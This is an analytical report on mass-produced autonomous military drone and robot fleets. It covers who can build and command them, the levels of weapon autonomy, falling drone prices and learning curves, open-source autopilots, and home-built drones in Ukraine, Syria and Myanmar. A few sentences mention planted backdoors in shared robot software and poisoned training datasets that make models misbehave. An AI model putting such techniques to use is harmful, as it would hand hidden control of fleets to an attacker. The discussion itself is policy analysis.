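# Mass-produced autonomous robot fleets: who can build them and who controls them

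## What is a large autonomous robot fleet, and why does it matter who commands one?

Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year by July 2026, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Two months later, former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones accounted for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

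A robot fleet is a large number of uncrewed machines, in the air, on the ground or at sea, under one command. No agreed number separates a large fleet from a small one. The single command matters more than the number, so ten thousand drones owned by ten thousand hobbyists are not a fleet. People use "autonomous" more loosely, both for an aircraft that can hold a course without a pilot and for a weapon that finds and attacks people with nobody watching.

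Armies have always consisted of people, who need pay and persuasion and can refuse an order. It matters who commands a large autonomous robot fleet because the fleet may need far fewer people.

### The machines

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into the target. Long-range one-way attack drones can hit targets much farther away. The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, can fly hundreds of kilometres and explodes when it arrives. "One-way" means that the drone is meant to be destroyed in the strike, so many FPV drones are also one-way drones.

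An uncrewed ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked robot that carries supplies, casualties or weapons. Thousands of them were operating along the front in eastern Ukraine by early 2026, according to an article excerpted on the link blog skybrian-links. Most hauled supplies or helped bring back the wounded, though the Ukrainian military had also tested some with turrets and remote-controlled machine guns.

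Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, and manufacturers build them mainly for civilian work such as moving goods in factories and warehouses. This report includes them because a robot that can handle stairs, doors and hand tools could also do some of a guard's work if its owner, or anyone able to change its software, wanted it to.

People can operate uncrewed robots remotely, so an uncrewed robot is not necessarily autonomous, but even specialist writing blurs the distinction. *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion piece in Arab News, describes as "fully autonomous" an operation in which Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used FPV drones and ground robots to make Russian troops surrender, with no Ukrainian soldier taking direct part in the assault. Yet a human operator has so far stayed in control of Ukraine's ground robots, according to Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's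 Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*. The brigade's soldiers were very probably steering the machines from a safer place.

### The ladder of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, which differ in how much of the work passes from a person to software.

| Rung | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Keeps the machine stable | Steers it all the way |
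| Automated navigation | Follows a route, if necessary without satellite positioning | Sets the destination and takes over for the task itself |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to the target, even if the link fails | Chooses the target |
| Autonomous target selection | Searches an area, picks a target and attacks it | Activates the machine and sets its limits |
| Swarm coordination | Shares out routes, tasks or targets among many machines | Gives the group a goal |

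Remote control, automated navigation and terminal guidance are in regular use in late 2026, but autonomous target selection is not, though the evidence on it is mixed. Software that coordinates a group of robots has entered service for cargo flights, while swarms that divide targets among themselves are still being tested.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) observes that most drones in the war still have a human pilot. The pilot's radio link is the weak point. By one account cited in the paper, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jamming blocks the signal or the target is out of range. One remedy is to connect the pilot and drone by optical cable, which jammers cannot block. Drones on a cable can now hit targets up to 30 km from the front line, according to Arab News. The other remedy is to move part of the pilot's work into software on the drone.

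Navigation was an early candidate for automation, because jammers also drown out GPS. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) lists the substitutes that Ukrainian firms have developed: inertial sensors that work out a position from the machine's own movements, triangulation from the ground, and cameras with software that recognises the terrain below. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a recent system that navigates for a whole group. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says that one of the first battalions to make regular use of the system doubled its cargo deliveries within a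 month.

Terminal guidance handles the last stretch of a drone's flight, where jamming is often worst. A pilot picks out the target on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps homing in even if the video cuts out. The newsletter Trench Art says the technique spread on a large scale in 2025 for FPV drones and in 2026 for the fixed-wing types that strike well behind the front. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) cites the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who says that Russian forces also already make extensive use of strike drones with onboard target recognition and terminal guidance.

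With terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the target, whereas an autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Observers disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, concluded that no single weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes, although each of those functions is increasingly common by itself. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) still placed a battlefield dominated by autonomous weapons in the future, but considered it plausible that hundreds to thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

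On the other side, Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian strike drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, as identifying and selecting targets independently, and makes a similar claim about the newer Geran-4. These accounts may differ less than they appear to. If a crew sends a drone to one stretch of road and the drone picks out a truck there, the software selected the truck, but a person had already narrowed the choice to whatever was on that road. Writers differ on whether that counts as the drone selecting its own target.

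The most specific claim of full autonomy concerns a Ukrainian test in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. It calls the mission a one-off. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the drones had cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI. The only source for the claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and it became public only in June 2026. Ukraine has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no system that can select and engage targets without a human. The lack of other known cases is also weak evidence that there have been none, because a drone with no data link may leave no operator log or video to check.

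A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another rather than each being steered separately by a person. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports a test in Oklahoma in which software from the US company Shield AI ran two very different types of aircraft together. A V-BAT circled overhead as a radio relay for fast Hornet attack drones, and the software changed courses and reassigned targets among the drones without human intervention. KSE Institute had already counted "swarm intelligence" among the things Ukraine fields in 2025, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) states that nobody has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Both can be right if the Ukrainian software helps a group fly and strike together but leaves the decision to attack to people.

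The ladder is slightly misleading here because a group of drones can coordinate without selecting any targets, as the cargo flights show. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes autonomy in each machine from autonomy in the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates many machines. It argues that the military's working definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the machine that strikes and omits the software that selects targets and directs force. That software also most directly affects how many people a fleet needs.

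### Diffusion and concentration

Cheap machines may lead to diffusion, with more actors able to field a force, including armed groups, companies and individuals as well as states. Software that runs many machines may also lead to concentration, by letting very few people command a force that has no soldiers.

Peter Layton, a defence analyst at the Griffith Asia Institute, argued in 2023 that controlling the technology would be impractical because much of it is commercial and already widespread. He expected smaller powers to shift to robots along with the great powers. Non-state groups also have armed drones, but they can still be far from having a fleet. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 233 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2022, which is less than one a day. In a 2026 assessment, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect that cheaper and more capable uncrewed systems may make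 quantity more valuable, which would favour the industrial powers that can mass-produce them.

How concentrated control of a fleet can become depends largely on how many machines one person can handle. If *N* machines are active at once and one person can handle *k* of them, the fleet needs about *N*/*k* operators, plus the people who repair, charge, load and move the machines. A thousand drones in the air need a thousand pilots if each pilot handles one, but only twenty if each handles fifty. The argument about robot-assisted coups starts from the point that fewer pilots means fewer people who might refuse an order.

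The number of people needed can fall a long way without autonomous target selection. A person who spends thirty seconds confirming each target proposed by software can get through 120 an hour. Requiring human approval for every strike therefore limits what the machines may do, but it does not guarantee that many humans take part.

Today's fleets still need many people. A University of New South Wales report by Oleksandra Molloy, summarised in Alvaro's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* (2026), finds that the judgement and technical skill of soldiers and operators remain central to success with drones. Policy is moving away from this reliance. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine’s frontline*, Fedorov wanted to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Remote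 work would not by itself reduce the number of pilots, though it might gather them in a few places where a commander could supervise them more closely. Briefly's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race* quotes Zelensky describing the end point as drones that fight with "no human involved, except the few who control AI systems".

Diffusion and concentration can happen together, because the number of forces can grow while the number of people each force needs shrinks. Suppose that two armies of 50,000 soldiers dominate a region, and that twenty years later ten fleets do, each with a staff of 100. The region then has five times as many forces, but the number of people who must cooperate to run them all has fallen from 100,000 to 1,000. The ten fleets might well deter one another across borders, but within each border a hundred people would still control the weapons.

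Either trend can also occur alone. Cheap drones that each need a pilot spread force to more actors without concentrating control of it among fewer people. A costly automated fleet that only one great power could afford would concentrate control without spreading force to more actors.

### Building, owning, operating and commanding

"Controlling" a fleet can mean having any of four powers, which different parties may hold. The builder makes the machines and usually writes their software. The owner has legal title and can sell or scrap them. The operator runs them day to day, and the commander decides what they are for and gives the orders.

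Suppose a port authority buys 2,000 patrol drones from a foreign manufacturer, which continues to send software updates. A security contractor's thirty staff fly the drones from an office, and under an emergency law the interior minister decides where the drones go and whom they follow. If the minister sends them after peaceful demonstrators, the port authority can try to withdraw them, the staff can refuse to fly them, and the manufacturer may be able to disable them from abroad. If software replaced the contractor, the owner and the commander would stay the same, but there would be no staff to refuse. If the manufacturer hid its own instructions in an update, it could command the fleet without owning any drones, at least until somebody noticed. In both cases, a public register of drone owners would still list the port authority.

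## How fast is the price of a military robot falling, and why?

A basic Ukrainian FPV drone costs about the same as it did three years ago, although it now does more. Long-range attack drones and humanoid robots have become much cheaper over the same period. American FPV drones have so far stayed near $5,000, although the Pentagon expected the price to fall as it bought more.

Reports on drone prices often mix up the price paid, the production cost and the official target. The price paid often covers a package that includes more than the aircraft. The production cost is what the maker spent, and a start-up with rich investors can sell below it for years. The official target is what a government hopes to pay.

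### Current prices

SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, puts the price of its Shrike 10 FPV drone at $400, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). Reporters were already quoting $400 to $500 for a basic FPV in 2023. Better versions cost more. *Gauntlet Phase 1*, from Inside Unmanned Systems, gives a range of roughly $300 to $1,500 for the Shrike family, which includes night, fibre-optic and computer-vision models. Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's drone-buying programme, told senators in March 2026 that Ukraine pays between $500 and just under $1,500 per FPV, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD placing first Drone Dominance orders this week*.

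American buyers pay more. The Marine Corps spent $17 million on about 8,000 Archer drones from the Californian start-up Neros, about $2,125 each. The Pentagon's much larger Drone Dominance Program allowed up to $5,000 per drone in its first round, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. A version of the same Shrike, which SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter had redesigned without Chinese parts, won that round.

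The best-known figures for long-range drones are estimates of what Russia spends on a Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN in 2025 that the cost had fallen from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000, and other analysts' estimates go as low as $20,000. Some of that fall came from Russia building the drones itself instead of buying them from Iran. The Pentagon says the US military's copy of the Shahed, called LUCAS, costs about $35,000. It has set much higher price limits for aircraft that fly farther. Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones*, reports a limit of $250,000 for a range of at least 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 km) and $130,000 for shorter ranges.

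| Machine | Figure | Kind of figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, Ukraine, basic model | $400 | Maker's figure | July 2026 |
| FPV drone, Ukraine, all types | $500 to under $1,500 | Pentagon estimate of price paid | March 2026 |
| FPV drone, US Marine Corps | About $2,125 | Price paid, by division | Reported 2026 |
| FPV drone, Drone Dominance first round | Up to $5,000 | Contract ceiling | March 2026 |
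| Shahed, Russia | $20,000 to $70,000 | Outside estimates of cost | 2025 |
| US drone with a range over 1,100 km | Under $250,000 | Official target | November 2026 |
| Tracked cargo robot, Ukraine | Very roughly $15,000 | Press reports | 2025 |
| Unitree Go2, four-legged | From $1,600 | List price | 2023 |
| Noetix Bumi, humanoid | About $1,400 | List price | October 2025 |
| Unitree R1, humanoid | From $5,900 | List price | July 2025 |

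The prices of the walking robots are the easiest to misread. Bumi is less than a metre tall, and its Chinese maker sells it for education and entertainment. Even the larger R1 is light and cannot carry much. A humanoid that could spend a working day moving boxes or standing guard costs several times as much. Still, a few years earlier most humanoids were laboratory machines that cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

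### Why the machines are cheap

An FPV drone consists of four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small computer on a carbon-fibre frame. Other industries paid to develop nearly all of these parts. Phone makers drove down the price of small cameras, motion sensors and low-power processors. Hobby pilots created a market for light motors and the circuits that control their speed, and electric cars created a larger one for batteries and power electronics, which humanoid robots also use. A drone maker therefore pays for the parts but very little for the research behind them. The links to civilian industry are often direct. The founders of Neros were competitive drone racers, and ModalAI, another American supplier, began inside the phone-chip company Qualcomm. Sacra's *Neros* notes that parts from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, turn up in improvised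 military drones around the world.

Higher volume then spreads the fixed costs over more drones. If moulds, test rigs and software cost a company $1 million, they add $100 to the cost of each drone if it makes 10,000, but only $1 if it makes a million. SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, according to Vincent Gardner, co-founder of its partner, in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Neros was making 2,500 a month at its first factory and planned to produce 100,000 at a new one by the end of 2026.

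A drone that flies only once also needs less engineering. It doesn't have to survive a landing or last for years, so the maker can leave out features that only add durability. Gardner thought many of the rival American entries "quite overengineered". One of them was probably Spirit, a sturdy reusable aircraft with two stacked rotors that sells commercially for $9,995 to $14,000.

Short design cycles also lower prices, because a maker that hears from the front every week soon learns which parts it can simplify or drop. Renegade, a Danish company whose drones fly in Ukraine, makes changes within days of hearing from operators. Requirements change about every 45 days, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, an account of an industry briefing by Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who handles testing for Drone Dominance. Burkardt argued that no company could keep up with that pace in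 every component, and advised firms that did not win to sell their best part to those that did. A maker that buys its radios can switch to a better or cheaper one the next month. The same pace also reduces the savings from volume, because buyers don't want large numbers of an outdated design.

Many small makers compete for these orders. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that 49 companies brought 79 aircraft to the program's June 2026 qualifying round. Large defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril had stayed out of the first round. In Europe, makers of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, now undercut one another by thousands of dollars, where arms makers' prices used to differ by millions, according to Livingstone (2026) in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price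 is everything*. But Metz expects only three or four large producers of basic attack drones to survive in the United States, according to Zoldi in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Each would make more drones and face fewer rivals, so its costs could fall further without its prices falling too.

### The learning curve

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. The usual formula is

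C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, which is the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If *b* is 0.32, each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost, and the learning rate is 20%.

The Pentagon published prices and quantities in advance for the Drone Dominance Program, a two-year effort, now worth $1.1 billion, to buy small one-way attack drones in four rounds. Military operators test the competing drones in a Gauntlet event, and the highest scorers receive the largest orders. The December 2025 plan began with 30,000 drones at $5,000 each and ended with a single order of 150,000 at $2,300 each, for about 340,000 drones in all (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*).

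The plan would have taken cumulative production from 30,000 drones to 340,000, which is 3.5 doublings, while the price fell to 46% of its starting level. That implied a learning rate of about 20%, meaning the price would fall by about 20% with each doubling. By June 2026 the Pentagon had a less ambitious target of more than 200,000 drones in total, at about $3,000 each. That is 2.7 doublings and a fall to 60% of the starting price, for a learning rate of about 17%.

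Both results are illustrations rather than measurements, mainly because their inputs are targets that officials kept changing. The price target was $2,300 in December, less than $2,000 when Metz spoke to senators in March, and $3,000 in June. In their written testimony from February, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) promised over 200,000 drones by January 2028, but the goal given at the March hearing was more than 300,000 by 2027.

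The calculation above assigns each price to the last drone in its order. Assigning each price to the middle drone instead, roughly the 15,000th and 265,000th, lowers the figure implied by the December plan from 20% to 17%.

The calculation's biggest omission is the drones that other countries had already built. Metz expected Ukraine alone to make five or six million similar drones in 2026. If we add five million earlier drones to both the starting and final totals, the whole American programme covers less than a tenth of one doubling of cumulative production, and no plausible learning rate could halve the price over so small an increase. The curve makes sense only as a description of American companies learning to build drones without Chinese parts.

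Even then, learning alone would close the price gap with Ukraine slowly. If the price falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, a drone that costs $5,000 after 30,000 have been built would not reach $400 until more than 75 million had been built. To match SkyFall's price, an American manufacturer would need cheaper parts as well as more production experience.

### Prices paid so far

In its first notice to industry, the Pentagon said that the price per drone would fall only after the second round, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’*. In the second-round plan, the estimated price was $5,500 for a drone that could strike at about 20 km and $4,500 for one that could fight inside buildings and trenches. The average across the plan's roughly 56,000 drones is about $5,000, the same as in the first round.

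The department announced the winners in September 2026 and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials called the new drones "cheaper, more capable" than the first batch but gave no prices. The best clue to the price is the largest order, 14,000 drones from Neros. Sacra values that order at more than $100 million including explosive payloads, or about $7,100 per armed drone. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) gives roughly $100 million as the company's total across all rounds so far. That total would also cover at least 4,400 drones from earlier orders, for an average of about $5,400. Neither figure is the price of a bare aircraft, so the drones may well have become somewhat cheaper, but there is no sign yet of a fall toward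 $3,000.

Differences in what each package includes probably explain much of the gap between these figures and the Marine Corps' $2,125. In the second round, 40% of the drones had to come with live munitions, 20% with reusable training munitions and 20% with night vision. Makers also had to supply spare batteries, chargers and propellers. The Army still wants FPV systems for under $2,000 each, according to GovCon Wire's *Neros Awarded $500M Army IDIQ for Archer Attritable Drones*.

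The price paid may also understate the production cost. The Pentagon pays a fixed price on delivery, and the makers bear the risk of development and manufacturing. Neros has raised about $371 million from investors, so it can afford to lose money on early orders if they lead to bigger ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's low bid reflects efficient production or investors' willingness to accept early losses.

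### What pushes prices up

Jamming is the main reason a $400 drone may not be enough, and every remedy adds cost, whether it is optical cable, terminal guidance or a frequency-hopping radio. A spool of optical fibre costs $100 or $1,000 depending on the country it comes from, and the $900 difference could buy two basic Ukrainian drones. Drone Dominance also requires a second communication link on every fibre drone, so the buyer pays for both.

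Thermal cameras, which detect heat and so work in the dark, are also expensive additions, as are the processors that run target recognition. The most expensive version of the Shrike costs about five times as much as the cheapest, which gives a rough sense of what the additions cost in total. More advanced autonomy raises the price further. The Merops Surveyor, an interceptor that can find its target without GPS or a radio link, sells for about $15,000, although it is also a different kind of aircraft.

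These additions can still be good value. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones reached 10 km, whereas all 11 types that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 km. If the price stayed near $5,000, the Pentagon got a much better drone for the same money. Unit prices also don't account for drones that never reach their targets. A $400 drone that hits its target one time in ten costs $4,000 per hit, while a $1,500 drone that succeeds half the time costs $3,000. The Pentagon's competition for long-range drones now ranks entries by the full cost of each successful strike, including the launcher, ground station and software.

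Bans on Chinese parts raise prices in the United States in particular. The Pentagon allowed some Chinese components in the first round of Drone Dominance, but planned to reject any drone with a Chinese motor or battery from the second round on. The Federal Communications Commission has separately banned, in effect, sales of new foreign-made drones, except for models the Pentagon has vetted, according to Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’*. That ban also shelters American makers from foreign competition at home.

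The Pentagon wanted every first-round drone delivered within four and a half months. After more than five, the programme's public tracker showed that the makers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 on order and that only three of the 11 companies had finished (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of permitted, non-Chinese sensors, motors, batteries and chips. The programme's managers had intended their orders to strain the supply of parts so that more companies would start making them.

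The government is now helping to finance those factories. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Offers Up to $450 Million Loan* (2026) describes a conditional loan to Neros for making motors, radios, sensors and batteries in the United States, partly for sale to other drone makers. If the new factories succeed, the extra cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers should shrink. But a cheap government loan shifts some of the expense to the lender, so it lowers the price of a drone without lowering what the country spends to get it.

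### Robots building robots

All the savings so far come from people making robots more efficiently. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if robots did the work instead. It describes three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers and make them much more productive. Later, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. The last stage relies on manufacturing at the scale of molecules and is much more speculative.

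The second stage matters most for the price of a robot. A drone's price includes the wages of the people who assembled it, made its motors, refined the metal for those motors and built the factory. If robots did all that work, most of those wages would disappear, and the price would mainly cover energy, land, raw materials and the return to the machines' owners. Manufacturers could also increase output without waiting to hire and train workers, because each new robot could help build the next.

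Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and AI able to do all the mental work, such a system could copy itself about once a year. Ten thousand robots would then become about ten million in ten years. At a 20% learning rate, those ten doublings would cut the price by 89%, taking a $5,900 humanoid to about $630. This assumes no faster learning per doubling than the Drone Dominance plan did; the price falls quickly because the doublings happen quickly. Any wage savings beyond the usual pace of learning would lower the price further.

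The argument depends on AI being able to plan and manage production without people, and on robots matching human hands at jobs such as threading cables or repairing a jammed machine. It also depends on enough energy and materials, owners who reinvest the output in more robots, and governments that let them build at that speed.

Critics can accept the first two assumptions and still doubt the speed. Automating only final assembly saves little, because if assembly wages make up a tenth of a drone's price, removing all the workers can cut the price by at most a tenth. Larger savings require robots in the mines, refineries and chip plants too, and the whole chain can double its output only as fast as its slowest part can. The late American drones are a small example, since the assemblers had designs and funded buyers but could not get enough motors and sensors. A chip plant takes years to build,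 and some of that time goes on permits, power connections and testing, which extra labor would not necessarily shorten.

Materials may also limit how far the price can fall. A robot needs copper, lithium and magnets however little labour goes into it, and a sudden rush to build millions would make those materials more expensive. Robots could plausibly ease this over decades by working in the mines and making poorer ores worth digging, but they are less likely to help during the first few doublings, when the new mines would not yet exist.

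Military requirements at the Ukrainian front change about every 45 days, so a factory that spends a year doubling itself could end up with many drones that the enemy has already learned to jam. New software might keep them useful, but if they need a different radio or camera, the owner has to refit the whole stock. A force for use against unarmed civilians would face much less pressure to redesign its drones, because its opponents would have no jammers or interceptors.

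## How much do open designs and open software help someone build a fleet?

Open designs make it much easier to build a first drone, but they help far less with building ten thousand. A small group can download flight software, plans and lessons that would take a team of engineers years to produce. The group still has to buy parts, test what works, and train pilots.

An open design is any hardware plan, control software or trained model that anyone may download and reuse. Hobbyists and university laboratories created many of these designs for civilian use.

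### What a builder can get for free

| Open layer | What it saves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe files for 3D printing | Designing the body | Motors, electronics, printing time and checks on each part |
| Flight-control software | Writing code that keeps an aircraft stable and on course | Adjusting it to each aircraft, and a radio link that survives jamming |
| Robot middleware | Writing code that connects sensors, planning software and motors | The robot's actual skills |
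| Trained models | Much of the data collection and computing | Examples of the particular task, and testing on the real machine |
| Published research | Finding out which methods work | Turning a method into dependable code |

ArduPilot and Betaflight are two widely used flight-control programs for small drones. Both read the aircraft's motion sensors many times a second and adjust the motors to keep it steady, and ArduPilot can also fly a planned route. Such programs take a long time to write from scratch, partly because some mistakes show up only when a drone crashes. The Robot Operating System (ROS), the best-known open middleware, carries messages between a robot's components. A team that adds a camera can connect it to existing mapping code instead of writing its own.

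Ukraine used ArduPilot, a free, open-source autopilot, in Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on bombers at airbases deep inside Russia. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago" in a comment quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. The software that recognised the aircraft took extra work. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the Ukrainians trained it on old aircraft in museums. The autopilot solved one engineering problem, but the operation depended mostly on secrecy and logistics. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* describes 18 months of planning, the smuggling of drones and explosives into Russia, and trucks that carried 117 drones close to the bases in purpose-built containers.

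### The risks of open robotics

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who directs a programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that roboticists have paid too little attention to who else uses their work. Both want robotics research to stay largely open.

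The most direct risk is that armies and armed groups reuse civilian work. Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight in drones that explode on impact. ROS-M is a version of ROS for developing military robots. The Islamic State has combined commercial drones with open ground-control software, which lets a person plan and follow a flight from a computer. The American and Chinese militaries have both reportedly used Llama, Meta's open language model. Righetti and Boulanin add that military use is not necessarily misuse, and many people would defend Ukraine's use of Betaflight.

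Shared code also creates a security risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to take over the robots that run it. Attackers can plant flaws too, as when unknown actors tried to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in XZ Utils, a tool distributed with Linux. Most ROS users say they invest too little in security. A planted flaw in popular robot software could give one party access to fleets that belong to many others, so openness affects who can control a fleet as well as who can build one.

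Somebody can "poison" a public dataset by adding examples that make models trained on it misbehave. General-purpose models that work on many kinds of robot are also becoming easier to misuse, because they need less engineering for each new task.

The likelihood that someone will misuse research depends on its subject, its maturity and how people can obtain it. Swarming research is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots, and a finished software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. Code in a public repository reaches more people than an article behind a paywall, though even experts may struggle to reuse the code without good documentation. The possible harm depends on who or what would suffer, whether it would happen once in one place or repeatedly on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly.

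Righetti and Boulanin suggest combining these judgements in a 3 x 3 risk matrix, in which the developer rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 1 or 2 calls for basic precautions at most, while a 9 calls for drastic ones, such as not publishing. The scores in between are less clear, because the matrix labels 3 as medium risk while its key counts it as low, and the key places 6 in both the medium and high bands. Depending on the result, the developer can accept the risk, avoid it, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or the government.

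The paper compares an open-source surgical robot with drone flight-control software but does not score them. The surgical robot might get a 1 for likelihood, since a person who wants to hurt somebody has much easier ways, and a 2 for severity, since it can harm only one patient at a time. Flight-control software would get a 3 for likelihood, because armed forces already use it, and a 2 or 3 for severity, because it can guide any number of aircraft. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the robot a score of 2 and the software a score of 6 or 9.

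Betaflight has been public for years, so all its earlier versions would stay in use even if its developers took the 9 as a reason to stop publishing. The matrix rates how much harm people could do with a piece of work, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how much harm publication would add. That may be almost none if an equally good program is already free. The score also leaves out the benefits, which Righetti and Boulanin would weigh separately, with a wide range of people taking part.

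### Groups that have built their own drones

The clearest figures on home assembly come from Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Minister urges Ukrainians to assemble FPV drone for army at home* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Fedorov, then the digital minister, was urging people to take a free course in building FPV drones at home, and that the project had supplied just over 100 to the military. In Espreso's *80% of drones Ukrainians assemble at home are of good quality*, the head of a charity that runs one such course says instructors have to test each drone before it goes to the front.

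Some volunteer groups became much larger. Social Drone, in Kyiv, began with three friends who assembled five to ten drones a week. A little over a year later, it had 1,200 volunteers and made about 700 a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine’s homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military’s needs*. That rate, about 3,000 a month, could supply roughly one brigade, which needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. OSW puts Ukraine's total for 2024 at about 2.2 million drones of all types, so a full year's work at Social Drone's rate would come to less than 2% of the national total.

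Volunteers with 3D printers have produced large numbers of parts. DrukArmy, a network of printer owners across Europe, says it has delivered 19 million items, including torches and antennas (Muir, 2026, *Ukraine is 3D-printing its way to victory*). Fabbaloo's *Secret Decentralized 3D Printing Networks Supply Drone Parts to Ukraine at Scale* reports that another network, with 400 operators, made 100 tonnes of parts. But an ordinary desktop printer makes plastic parts, and a drone also needs motors, a battery and electronics.

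Output of complete printed drones ranges from a handful to, probably, many thousands. The American company Firestorm Labs printed 12 drones aboard a US Navy ship during a Pacific voyage, according to TechRadar's *3D-printed drones built on a US Navy ship for the first time*. The Ukrainian maker Wild Hornets prints parts for interceptors on rows of desktop machines. 3D Printing Industry's *Ukraine Deploys 3D Printed Drones to Combat Russian Shahed Swarms* reports that the government has ordered tens of thousands of interceptors, but does not give Wild Hornets' share. Printing can evidently contribute to mass production when a state pays for it.

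Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the rebel group that led the overthrow of the Syrian government in December 2024, had much less money. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) traces the group's drone production back to 2019. Small teams worked in safehouses, printed the parts they could not easily buy, and tested the finished drones, while pilots trained on simulators and then outdoors. Lawfare reports that the drone unit had been experimenting for ten years and carried out up to 20 strikes a day in the final offensive. The offensive lasted less than two weeks, so the total number of strikes was probably below 280. One warehouse held at least 200 drones, according to DroneXL's *How Drone Warfare Transformed Syria’s Civil War* (2024). Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent HTS 20 experts and about 150 FPV drones. Based on these public figures, HTS seems to have had hundreds of drones,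 after at least five years of work and with some foreign help.

Rebels in Myanmar began using drones within a year of the 2021 coup. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar*, a drone unit in Karenni State worked from downloaded plans and YouTube lessons, often on mobile phones because it had few laptops. The unit printed some components because replacements could take five months to arrive through the jungle. Members of another unit told Reuters they had bought components one by one and spent four to five months on testing.

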